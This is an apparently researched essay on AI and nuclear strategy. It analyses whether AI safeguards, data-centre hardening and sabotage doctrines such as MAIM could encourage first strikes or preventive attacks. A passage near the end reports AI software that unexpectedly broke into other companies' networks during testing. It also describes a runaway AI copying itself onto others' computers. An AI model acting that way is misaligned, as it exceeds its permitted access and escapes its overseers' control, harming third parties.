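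Even so, disease is probably a small part of what any state could threaten in retaliation. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons, so a government that announced a biological deterrent would be admitting a breach, and secret weapons would deter nobody. An epidemic also works slowly and can spread back to the country that started it. Weakening this threat therefore does little to reduce the deterrent of a rival that has better ways to retaliate.

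Cyber retaliation is more plausible. To do serious damage quickly, a state usually needs to have broken into the other side's networks beforehand, so a defender that finds and closes these routes removes part of its rival's ability to retaliate before any war begins. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is still a big open question whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. Cyber defence also protects a country's own command systems, which gives its leaders less reason to fire in a hurry, so it could either increase or reduce stability.

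Much depends on whether the protection has to be switched on in advance. Protection that takes a week to switch on favours the side that starts the war, because an attacker chooses the date and can hand out drugs and disconnect sensitive networks beforehand, while the victim of a surprise attack can't. Always-on protection, such as well-patched software, helps a country about equally whoever starts the war.

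### An example with and without nuclear weapons

Let n be the share of a country that nuclear retaliation would destroy, and b the share of the remainder that AI-enabled retaliation would destroy, through disease or cyberattack. The total damage is then:

D = 1 − (1 − n)(1 − b)

With invented values of n = 0.6 and b = 0.2, nuclear weapons destroy 0.6 of the country and the other attacks destroy a fifth of what remains, so the total damage is 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68. Safeguards that halve b to 0.1 would lower the total to 0.64, a reduction of only about 6 per cent. If the rival has no nuclear weapons, so that n = 0, the same safeguards would halve the total from 0.2 to 0.1.

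Reducing b by one percentage point reduces the total by 1 − n percentage points. Against an arsenal that could destroy 95 per cent of the country (n = 0.95), halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 would save 0.5 per cent of the country.

The effect on a leader's decision is also small. Suppose nuclear damage would be 0.6 if she struck first and 0.8 if the enemy did. Without safeguards, she expects total damage of 0.68 from starting the war and 0.84 from suffering an attack, so striking first looks better once she puts the chance of an enemy attack above 81 per cent. If the safeguards halve b only when she has had time to prepare, the damage from starting the war falls to 0.64 and the threshold to 76 per cent. No intelligence service can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely. If neither side had nuclear weapons, she would expect damage of 0.2 without safeguards whoever struck first, and would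 have no reason to hurry. The same safeguards would then lower the threshold from 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of the safeguards, because it treats the two kinds of damage as independent. Hospitals, vaccine factories and power stations are in or near the cities that the missiles would hit. After a nuclear reply, the outbreak teams might have little left to work with, and b could rise.

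However, the example leaves out wars that both sides expect to stay below the nuclear level. A rival that lost a few satellites would be unlikely to fire missiles at cities, and might well answer with a cyberattack. In such a conflict n is close to zero even between nuclear powers, so good network defence could make a government readier to strike first. The attack would be limited, but the government would still have to worry that it might escalate.

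The effect of safeguards on a state's readiness to launch an all-out first strike depends on whether its rival has a secure nuclear force. Whether any force will stay secure is disputed, because AI might also help an attacker find or disable the weapons.

### Could AI remove the nuclear reply?

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if AI as capable as people leaves nuclear deterrence intact, whoever builds it first will not rule the world. If such AI undermines deterrence, LawAI expects states to take high-risk steps to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike.

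In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think advanced AI could produce two grades of "superweapons". Some would give a state "subnuclear dominance", for instance through a sudden cyberattack that destroys a rival's critical infrastructure but leaves its nuclear weapons usable. Others would overturn the nuclear balance and give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. Such a monopoly is close to what other writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Possible weapons of this second grade include sensors that expose submarines throughout the ocean, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and an anti-missile system good enough to remove an adversary's ability to strike back.

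Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, went through a similar list in their interview with 80,000 Hours and were much more doubtful. Their list also included attacks on the networks that carry launch orders.

Missile submarines are the hardest targets, and Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate them reliably underwater could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate. Such a system would combine signals too faint for a human analyst to use: sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and slight surface wakes that radar satellites might detect. Underwater drones could add to the coverage.

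Winter-Levy thinks physics will continue to make submarines hard to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and sound arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of shipping. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. A state hiding its submarines can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to stay reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

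Cold War history offers some support for the opposing view. American forces were good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, because the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, this never came close to making a disarming strike possible, because the attacker has to find every boat. If five submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all five is only 77 per cent. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

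Mobile launchers are easier to find, since AI is already good at picking objects out of large sets of images. The United States collects more satellite pictures than its analysts can examine, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing supply pictures to train AI on. An attacker also doesn't need to know a launcher's exact location. In most unclassified models, the attacker destroys the whole area where the launcher could be hiding, so AI that shrinks this area saves many warheads.

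But a launcher can still drive away after an analyst has found it. Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the attacker must track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to the weapons and hit them before they move. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as the road netting and decoy vehicles Lalwani mentions, which don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

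AI may also make forces easier to hide. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI could serve as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective and so lets nuclear deterrence hold. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but list the machine among the superweapons that might undermine deterrence. Both could be right, since deception would hide an attacker's preparations as well as a defender's launchers. The defender probably gains more, because an attacker who aims at decoys loses the war it started, while a defender who misses the preparations may still have submarines at sea that can retaliate.

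Attacks on command systems are the most uncertain part of the dispute. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to matter here. The American command network has more than 150 component systems, and some almost certainly have flaws. Yet an attacker can't test its malware on the real target, and if it stays inside the network to keep its access, the other side may discover the intrusion and mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Disabling the network also might not prevent retaliation. British submarines may carry written instructions from the prime minister to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter for the same situation. Cyberattacks may be most useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons strike.

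Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reaches a similar view about AI systems more capable than people in every strategically important field. States can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. Even exotic methods, such as swarms of tiny drones, would be unlikely to disable every missile, and dozens of warheads might survive.

Missile defence would have to deal with those. According to Pimpale, the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would use up all 44 on eleven warheads. Even if the interceptors fail independently, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one warhead gets through. AI might help by telling warheads from decoys, but it would need data about the decoys, and rivals can corrupt that data by staging misleading missile tests.

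### How much destruction is enough?

Most of these objections show that an attacker could not be sure of destroying everything. They are decisive only if anything less is useless.

In an interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy describes a long-running disagreement over how much a state gains by destroying most of a rival's arsenal. The prevailing academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is hugely different from losing twenty. They also think a rival will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States can limit the damage.

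Damage limitation has long been American government policy. That makes it the more important view here, even if the academics are right about what would follow a first strike, because a safeguard affects the decision to strike through what leaders believe. A government that already sees a meaningful difference between losing two cities and losing twenty has a reason to count lives saved by vaccines in the same way.

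Leaders may also overrate the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects users to trust new military uses of AI too much at first and too little later. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous, because leaders who believe AI has given them superior surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. His model is conceptual and untested.

A rapid advance would make it harder for the other side to adapt. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state responds. He worries most about AI that analyses existing intelligence better, because the threatened state might not notice that anything had changed. A state can deploy nets and decoys quickly, but its main forces change slowly. According to Generous and colleagues, the United States formally began building its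 first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, and accept that this could lead to a destabilising arms race.

A state able to disarm a rival would not necessarily do so. The United States alone had nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it, let alone risk the country's survival on it. Delaney adds that even a state certain to win might judge the likely losses too great, for example if a few of its cities were still at risk.

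On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger argument about a disarming strike. Their case rests on physical limits and cheap countermeasures, while the other side relies mostly on what AI might invent. But they have shown only that an attacker could not count on escaping retaliation, not that retaliation would always do more damage than a desperate government might accept. Even if deterrence survives, the steps states take to preserve it could be dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that they might build more warheads, drive launchers faster or let junior commanders launch, all of which raise the risk of an accident or an arms race. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

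### Several partial measures at once

The most serious version of the argument doesn't depend on any single technology working perfectly. Pimpale assumes that AI-assisted searches will miss some submarines and launchers, and that some missiles will leave their silos before the attacker's warheads arrive. Missile defence would then face a weakened retaliation of perhaps a few dozen missiles, which is the kind limited defences handle best. AI could also make a far larger defence affordable by cutting the cost of each interceptor by about a factor of ten. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI might need two to five years to build these capabilities, and places the scenario in the mid-2030s.

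A lagging state could respond by threatening retaliation that doesn't depend on missiles. Pimpale discusses biological weapons and "salted" bombs, which a country would set off on its own territory so that the wind carried their fallout to the enemy. But these weapons are a "wasting asset", because the state has to announce them to deter anyone, which lets the leading state protect itself in advance.

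This is the closest published statement to the claim about safeguards, but Pimpale is writing about doomsday weapons, and applying the argument to outbreak teams built for use against terrorists is an inference. Pimpale thinks doomsday weapons could still deter, because a few million people in the leading country might die despite its preparations.

The formula shows how the measures could add up. Suppose the rival has responded to doubts about its missiles by building up its AI-enabled reply to b = 0.4, and safeguards can halve b. All the values are invented and, as before, based on the assumption that missile defence works best after a first strike.

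| The attacker has | Nuclear damage (n) | AI-enabled damage (b) | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the measures | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Safeguards only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Missile defence only | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| AI-guided strikes only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| AI-guided strikes and missile defence | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

If a leader in a crisis would accept losing up to 30% of the country, only the full combination makes an attack acceptable. The same outbreak teams and network defences save 8% of the country when the rival's nuclear force is intact and 18% when it is mostly gone. So a safeguard that looks harmless today could later help make a first strike acceptable because of weapons that other agencies have built.

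A surprise attack is hard to combine with missile defence. Pimpale's attack works best in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few of their submarines at sea. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could then reach inland targets in under ten minutes, before leaders had time to order a reply. But the defence would take three to five years to build and would be very hard to disguise, so the target would have time to disperse its launchers and enlarge its arsenal. Pimpale acknowledges this, and relies on the attacker's better AI to stay ahead of each countermeasure.

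Peacetime is also when leaders have the least reason to attack, a difficulty shared by Fetter's calculations for the 1990s. In a crisis, when a frightened government might consider striking first, the launchers leave their garrisons and more submarines put to sea. In the table, that would raise n again and reduce the safeguards' contribution.

The rival could also retaliate in ways that neither interceptors nor vaccines would stop. Winter-Levy mentions nuclear devices smuggled into a country in advance and underwater drones released near ports. Pimpale doubts that Russia's nuclear torpedo would be much of a threat, because sonar near coastal cities could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could destroy it. Even so, the attacker would have to be certain that none of these weapons would work.

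### What would show a government thinking this way?

The most direct evidence would be an official estimate of a country's own losses after striking first that included how far outbreak response or network defence would reduce those losses. Governments have made similar calculations. Kent's Pentagon study of the 1960s covered fallout shelters as well as interceptors. A secret American study in 1983, cited by Pimpale, found that under generous assumptions a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. A document that combined both kinds of calculation, with biodefence in place of shelters, would nearly settle the question.

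The size of a programme would be weaker evidence. A government preparing for terrorists or natural outbreaks might plan for one disease starting in a few places. One preparing to absorb retaliation would want to handle several diseases in many cities at once, with the power down and some hospitals destroyed. But a government that only feared a Russian or Chinese attack would want the same. Leaders asking how ready the outbreak teams were before approving an offensive operation would be stronger evidence.

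Researchers could also test the idea with a crisis game. They would give officials the same confrontation and tell half of them, chosen at random, that new safeguards had halved the harm from biological and cyber retaliation. In some games the rival's nuclear force would be secure, and in others its security would be in serious doubt. If the damage-limitation argument is right, the safeguards should make players readier to strike first mainly when they doubt the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the safeguards made no difference even then, the argument would be much weaker.

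## Might a rival strike before the protection is in place?

A safeguard takes time to build, so a rival that expects to be worse off once it is finished has a reason to attack before then. Such an attack would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. Several writers have applied the theory of preventive war to the race for advanced AI. Applying it to safeguards such as outbreak teams requires a further inference.

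### Why promises may not prevent a war

War destroys things both sides want, so two governments that can foresee how a war would end should prefer to settle without fighting. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, credit the political scientist Robert Powell with the canonical example of why they may fight anyway. Powell showed in 2006 that bargaining can collapse when the balance of power is shifting, even if each side knows everything about the other's strength and aims. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The rising state can promise to treat its rival generously later, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise.

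Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute resources that will yield 20 this year and 80 in all the years after. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so it expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war now. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 0.2, and a war would bring it only 0.2 × 80 − 10 = 6, so its rival will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival gives up the whole 20 this year, the declining state gets at most 26 by waiting, so it attacks.

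Both would have done better by splitting the resources 60 to 40, since the rival expects only 30 from the war. But the declining state cannot guarantee that it would receive its share in later years. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.55, a war next year would still bring it 34, and it could get up to 54 by waiting. A small shift in power therefore need not lead to war, and a slow one gives the two sides time to adjust.

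Patell and Guest apply the argument to a United States on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage. Governments keep promises partly because breaking them damages their reputation, but that damage may look trivial beside the gains from dominating every rival. American intentions could also change with a new president, or as dominance came within reach. Patell and Guest still think some reassurance is possible, mainly because rivals can't be certain that the advantage is achievable or that the United States would abuse it.

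Most safeguards shift the balance of power far too little to give a rival reason to strike early. They barely reduce the total damage a nuclear-armed rival could do, as the earlier example showed, and no government would start a nuclear war to prevent so small a gain. The argument for striking early is stronger when a safeguard protects something that might itself overturn the balance, such as a project to build far more capable AI.

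### Sabotage as a deterrent

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known account of how rivals would respond to such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would see a rival's superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) as a threat to its survival. The rival could use the system to dominate everybody else, or lose control of it, in which case everybody might suffer. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was complete. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to bid for dominance.

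Sabotage would start mildly and escalate. A state might first interfere covertly with a training run, the long computation that produces a model, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether the milder measures are enough.

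Delaney sets out possible steps in a Chinese campaign against American AI. China could hire local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections, assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles at data centres. The extreme options are small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

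The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other in reply to an attack. But MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics. A state disrupts a rival's project because the project is dangerous, and it doesn't matter whether anyone can prove who did it. They compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption. Under the definitions used here, it would usually be preventive, since the saboteur acts before the rival has a weapon to use.

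The clearest trigger Hendrycks and Khoja propose for a strike is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human researchers. A small lead could then grow quickly. They cite projections that going from recursion to superintelligence would take months to years, which would leave rivals time to intervene.

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans for it. The recommendation is that states make the result less chaotic by telling each other which projects they would attack, preparing cyberattacks so they need not use missiles, accepting inspections, and building large data centres away from towns so that an attack kills fewer people.

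All of this requires AI projects to stay easy to damage, as Hendrycks and Khoja think they are now. The most advanced projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow a developer relative to its competitors.

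### Hardening the data centres

Hardening a data centre means making it more difficult to rob, corrupt or destroy. There are good reasons to do this besides winning a war. Terrorists might steal a powerful model, and an attacker who tampered with one might make it behave dangerously. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities that would protect models even from the most capable states. These would use, for example, devices that let data flow in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical parts of the system work as intended. RAND believes developers could build such facilities today.

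But physical security that keeps thieves out of a data centre also keeps out saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues call burying data centres infeasible and unwise. They compare an understanding not to fortify AI projects with the ABM Treaty. By that comparison, hardening a data centre is like building the limited missile defences that Fetter criticised.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state did so and refused to negotiate or open its projects to inspection, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They don't list those steps, but they expect that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting a rival's project or stealing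 its best models. This is the closest thing to a published claim that protecting AI could provoke an attack.

Theft gives a lagging state a way to keep up without fighting. Delaney points out that if such a state can still steal models late in the race, it may never face a large gap, and so may never need to attack. Protection against theft removes this option, even if its only purpose is to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists.

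Strong cybersecurity without physical protection may be the worst combination, because a rival that can no longer hack a project can still bomb it. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals who could see more of the work would have less reason to use missiles. He suggests that people who favour the race should harden US data centres early. He does not choose between the two, and the trade-off is difficult for anyone worried about both terrorists and rival states.

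### A window that closes

Suppose a rival thinks an AI project will cause it a loss of 100 with probability q. Sabotaging the project would cause the rival a loss of 8, and would succeed with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 after the project is hardened. (All these numbers are invented.) Sabotage is worthwhile now if 0.5 × 100q is greater than 8, so q must be above 0.16. After hardening, 0.1 × 100q must be greater than 8, so q must be above 0.8. If the rival's estimate of q lies between 0.16 and 0.8, sabotage is worthwhile now but will not be after hardening.

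The effect on timing is clearest when the rival can learn by waiting. Suppose q is 0.4 and the rival will know for certain within a year, while it can still act, whether the project is dangerous. The table gives the rival's expected loss, including any loss from carrying out sabotage.

| The rival's choice | No hardening planned | Hardening complete within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the project now | 28 | 28 |
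| Wait, and sabotage it only if it proves dangerous | 23.2 | 39.2 |
| Never act | 40 | 40 |

If nobody plans to harden the project, the rival does best to wait, because there is a 60 per cent chance that it will turn out to have no reason to attack. If hardening is on the way, the rival does best to attack now, even though the project is no more dangerous than before, because proof that it had a reason to attack would come too late to be of much use. On these figures, attacking now is the better choice whenever q is above about 0.17.

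Once the hardening is finished, the same rival, with the same estimate of 0.4, would leave the project alone. The danger is therefore greatest between the announcement and the completion, much as SDI's critics feared the years in which Reagan's shield would be partial. A developer could avoid this dangerous period by building a secure data centre before any foreign government was worried about it.

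Several researchers at RAND favour hardening because of the security it would bring once complete. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to destroy it in a first strike. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace rested on each side's inability to disarm the other rather than on a standing threat to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, as one of several ways to avoid a strategic disaster regardless of who is ahead.

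The two camps use different Cold War analogies. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a data centre like a city under the ABM Treaty, where vulnerability on both sides keeps the peace. Mazarr treats it like a missile silo, which is safer for everybody if an enemy can't destroy it. The silo comparison suits a data centre that runs a country's network defences, since its owner would not have to use it in a hurry. A project that might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage is more like a reactor that could soon supply a bomb programme. Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor before it could supply one, and if better protection had been on the way, Israel would only have had a reason to strike sooner.

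Mazarr would reject the comparison with a reactor. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single project could give one state control over the others. If he is right, q is small and the window hardly matters.

### Cyber weapons that lose their value

A similar problem could arise with cyber defences. A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw in the target's software that the defender hasn't found, and it stops working once the defender repairs that flaw. Using the weapon may also reveal the flaw. AI that helps defenders find and repair flaws would be a valuable safeguard against large cyberattacks, but it would also shorten the useful life of every government's cyber weapons.

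An attack that relies on three separate flaws fails if any one of them is repaired. If each flaw has a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year, the attack has a 73 per cent chance of still working by then. If AI-assisted repair lowers each flaw's chance to 50 per cent, the attack's chance falls to 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attack is worth 10 to its owner if used today for spying or minor sabotage and 100 if used in a war, and that the chance of war next year is 20 per cent. If the attack has to remain usable until the end of the year, keeping it is worth 0.73 × 0.2 × 100, or about 15, when repairs are slow, so the owner keeps it. When repairs are fast, keeping it is worth only 2.5, so the owner uses it today. Better defence could therefore create a "use it or lose it" incentive.

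The problem also bears on MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues count software exploits among the means of sabotage. Faster repair would make AI projects harder to hack, along with power grids and banks. A state that relied on hacking to hold back a rival's AI could therefore lose its mildest option, even if the rival had done nothing aimed at that state.

There appears to be no published evidence that a state has ever launched a cyberattack because it expected to lose the ability to do so, and the incentive to strike early may be weak in practice. A government rarely knows when defenders will find a particular flaw, so it has no clear deadline for using it. Many operators are also slow to install repairs, a delay that Hendrycks and colleagues call patch lag, so some cyberweapons stay usable for a long time. Attackers can also use AI to look for new flaws, and if they find them as fast as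 defenders remove the old ones, their stockpile of usable flaws does not shrink.

A state can have an incentive to use a cyber weapon without having an incentive to start a war. In the example, the owner uses it in peacetime for spying or minor sabotage, which states already do. The danger is greater in a crisis, when a government already expects to fight within weeks and sees the other side rapidly repairing its systems. If it waits, many of the cyber weapons it had planned to use on the first day of fighting might no longer work.

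### Could a rival know when to act?

Rivals need to know roughly how far a project has got, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often won't. Spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much and are far harder to see. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

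Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Since missing one could be fatal, a frightened government may prefer to attack on weak evidence. Its rival, anticipating this, may attack first to protect its own project. Schelling described the same dynamic as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

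MIRI's essay adds that there may be no clear threshold for rivals to watch for, because a model that is good at ordinary programming will also be good at AI research, and developers can keep improving it after the main training is over. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular because Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and that threat is weak until inspections show when to carry it out.

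Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that mild sabotage can show a rival what will not be tolerated, and that much of the criticism is about the danger of racing to superintelligence, which would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

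The last point is fair, and it also applies to safeguards, because a rival with poor information might attack before hardening is complete even if no government had ever endorsed MAIM. The appeal to ambiguity is less convincing. A vague threat can deter a government from doing something it knows is provocative, such as attacking a power grid. It is much less likely to deter a company from installing better locks against thieves if the company has no idea that a foreign government might regard them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

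### Would sabotage work?

MIRI's essay argues that most sabotage would only cause delays. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and development slowed but never stopped. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

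If sabotage only delays a project, a determined saboteur has to threaten more than sabotage. MIRI's essay describes this as a move from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival's leaders would have to spend money on protection that they could have spent on research, and they might choose a less risky way to develop AI. But MAIM could then cause some of the hardening that its supporters want to avoid.

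Hardening is also less provocative when sabotage is unlikely to work. If an attack has only a 15 per cent chance of success today, it is worthwhile in the example only when q is above 0.53, so a rival that puts the danger at 0.4 has no reason to act before or after hardening. The closing window should therefore be a greater worry for supporters of MAIM who think that AI projects are easy to disrupt than for critics who think that it would not work.

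### Would a rival take the risk?

Escalation is a more serious obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that America's 2018 nuclear policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader who feared American superintelligence might fear nuclear retaliation more. In the example, a 5 per cent chance of a war in which the rival would lose 1,000 adds 50 to the expected loss from sabotage, raising it to 58. Attacking now can prevent a loss of at most 50, so the rival would do better not to attack, whatever the value of q.

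History mostly supports this caution. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell argued in the 1940s for confronting the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and that the United States was interested in stopping China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. Neither led to an attack. The preventive strikes that did take place, on Iraq in 1981 and more recently on Iran, were against countries without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided any major direct war with each other. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of an existing conflict with the United States.

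*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic treatment of this question. It considers three scenarios in which the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, might tempt a state to start a war. It concludes that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

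Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises the argument that a state's decision to strike first depends on four things: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a lagging state has time to catch up and little reason to risk a strike. The risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and a lasting military advantage for whichever state gets there first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the uncomfortable implication that convincing politicians of AI's power could make war more likely.

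The RAND version recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice. The reasoning is that a rival would not be tempted to launch an attack that would fail. This fits the figures for a project that is already secure, but the summary does not cover an attack during construction.

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and Burdette at opposite extremes of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is. Part of the gap may come from what each is predicting. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly expect sabotage, which can be covert and limited, whereas Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is of the chance of war. It is quite possible that states will often hack each other's AI projects without ever going to war over them.

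Delaney's estimate supports this reading. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. This is one analyst's judgement, and most of it concerns events short of war, but the probability is too high to ignore.

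Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't need much persuading to prepare for sabotage, since their intelligence services already spy on rivals and plan cyberattacks. Mazarr sees no sign that either Washington or Beijing yet expects a sudden and decisive loss of power, though he accepts that this could change. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* adds that uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more frightened, or reluctant to take a great risk over a danger they can't measure.

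Burdette and Demelash also think that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The government most tempted to strike a data centre before it is secure might therefore be the one in the lead, because its rival's project would soon be out of reach. The leading state would have better intelligence and cyber weapons, and perhaps more confidence that it could control what followed.

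A rival that expects to lose its chance to act once the protection is in place seems much more likely to step up hacking than to start a war. Covert sabotage takes few resources and is easy to deny, and a state that has failed to build the best models can get much of what it wants by stealing them. A rise in intrusions after AI companies announced major security upgrades, but before they completed them, would suggest that rivals were reasoning this way, though it would be weak evidence on its own because ordinary thieves have the same reason to hurry.

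## Can detection and response be mistaken for preparation to attack?

A rival may fear a safeguard because it understands what the safeguard will do, or because it mistakes a measure against terrorists or runaway software for a step towards war. The security dilemma is at its worst when outsiders can't tell defensive work from offensive work. The risk that AI safeguards will be misread has to be inferred from what the tools do, but they can be compared with biodefence, which has long aroused suspicion.

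### What an outsider would see

If the United States wanted early warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks, it would learn most by putting software inside the foreign networks that attackers use. Software that can read the traffic on a Chinese network will also collect much that is unrelated to attacks, and the United States may be able to use the same access to cause damage. A Chinese engineer who found the software could see what it can do, but not whether it was put there to detect attacks or to prepare one. Outbreak surveillance abroad is less threatening, but a laboratory that tests samples from a foreign garrison town also learns how healthy the soldiers are.

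A response team raises a similar problem. If a runaway AI system has copied itself onto other people's computers, the team has to find the copies, get into the machines and stop the copies running. When some of those machines are abroad, the team may have to do this without permission. The same skills would let it disable a foreign AI project, which is what MAIM's supporters want states to be able to do.

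Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing. An analysis in The National Interest, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarises, warns that a state could mistake such an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate before finding out what had happened. A government team chasing the software through the same network would make the accident look more deliberate.

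Output filters are the easiest safeguard to recognise as defensive, because they work inside a company's own product. However, a filter's developers need to know what a dangerous answer looks like, so they have to test unfiltered models on dangerous tasks. This testing closely resembles the part of biodefence that has caused the most suspicion.

### Why biodefence looks like weapons work

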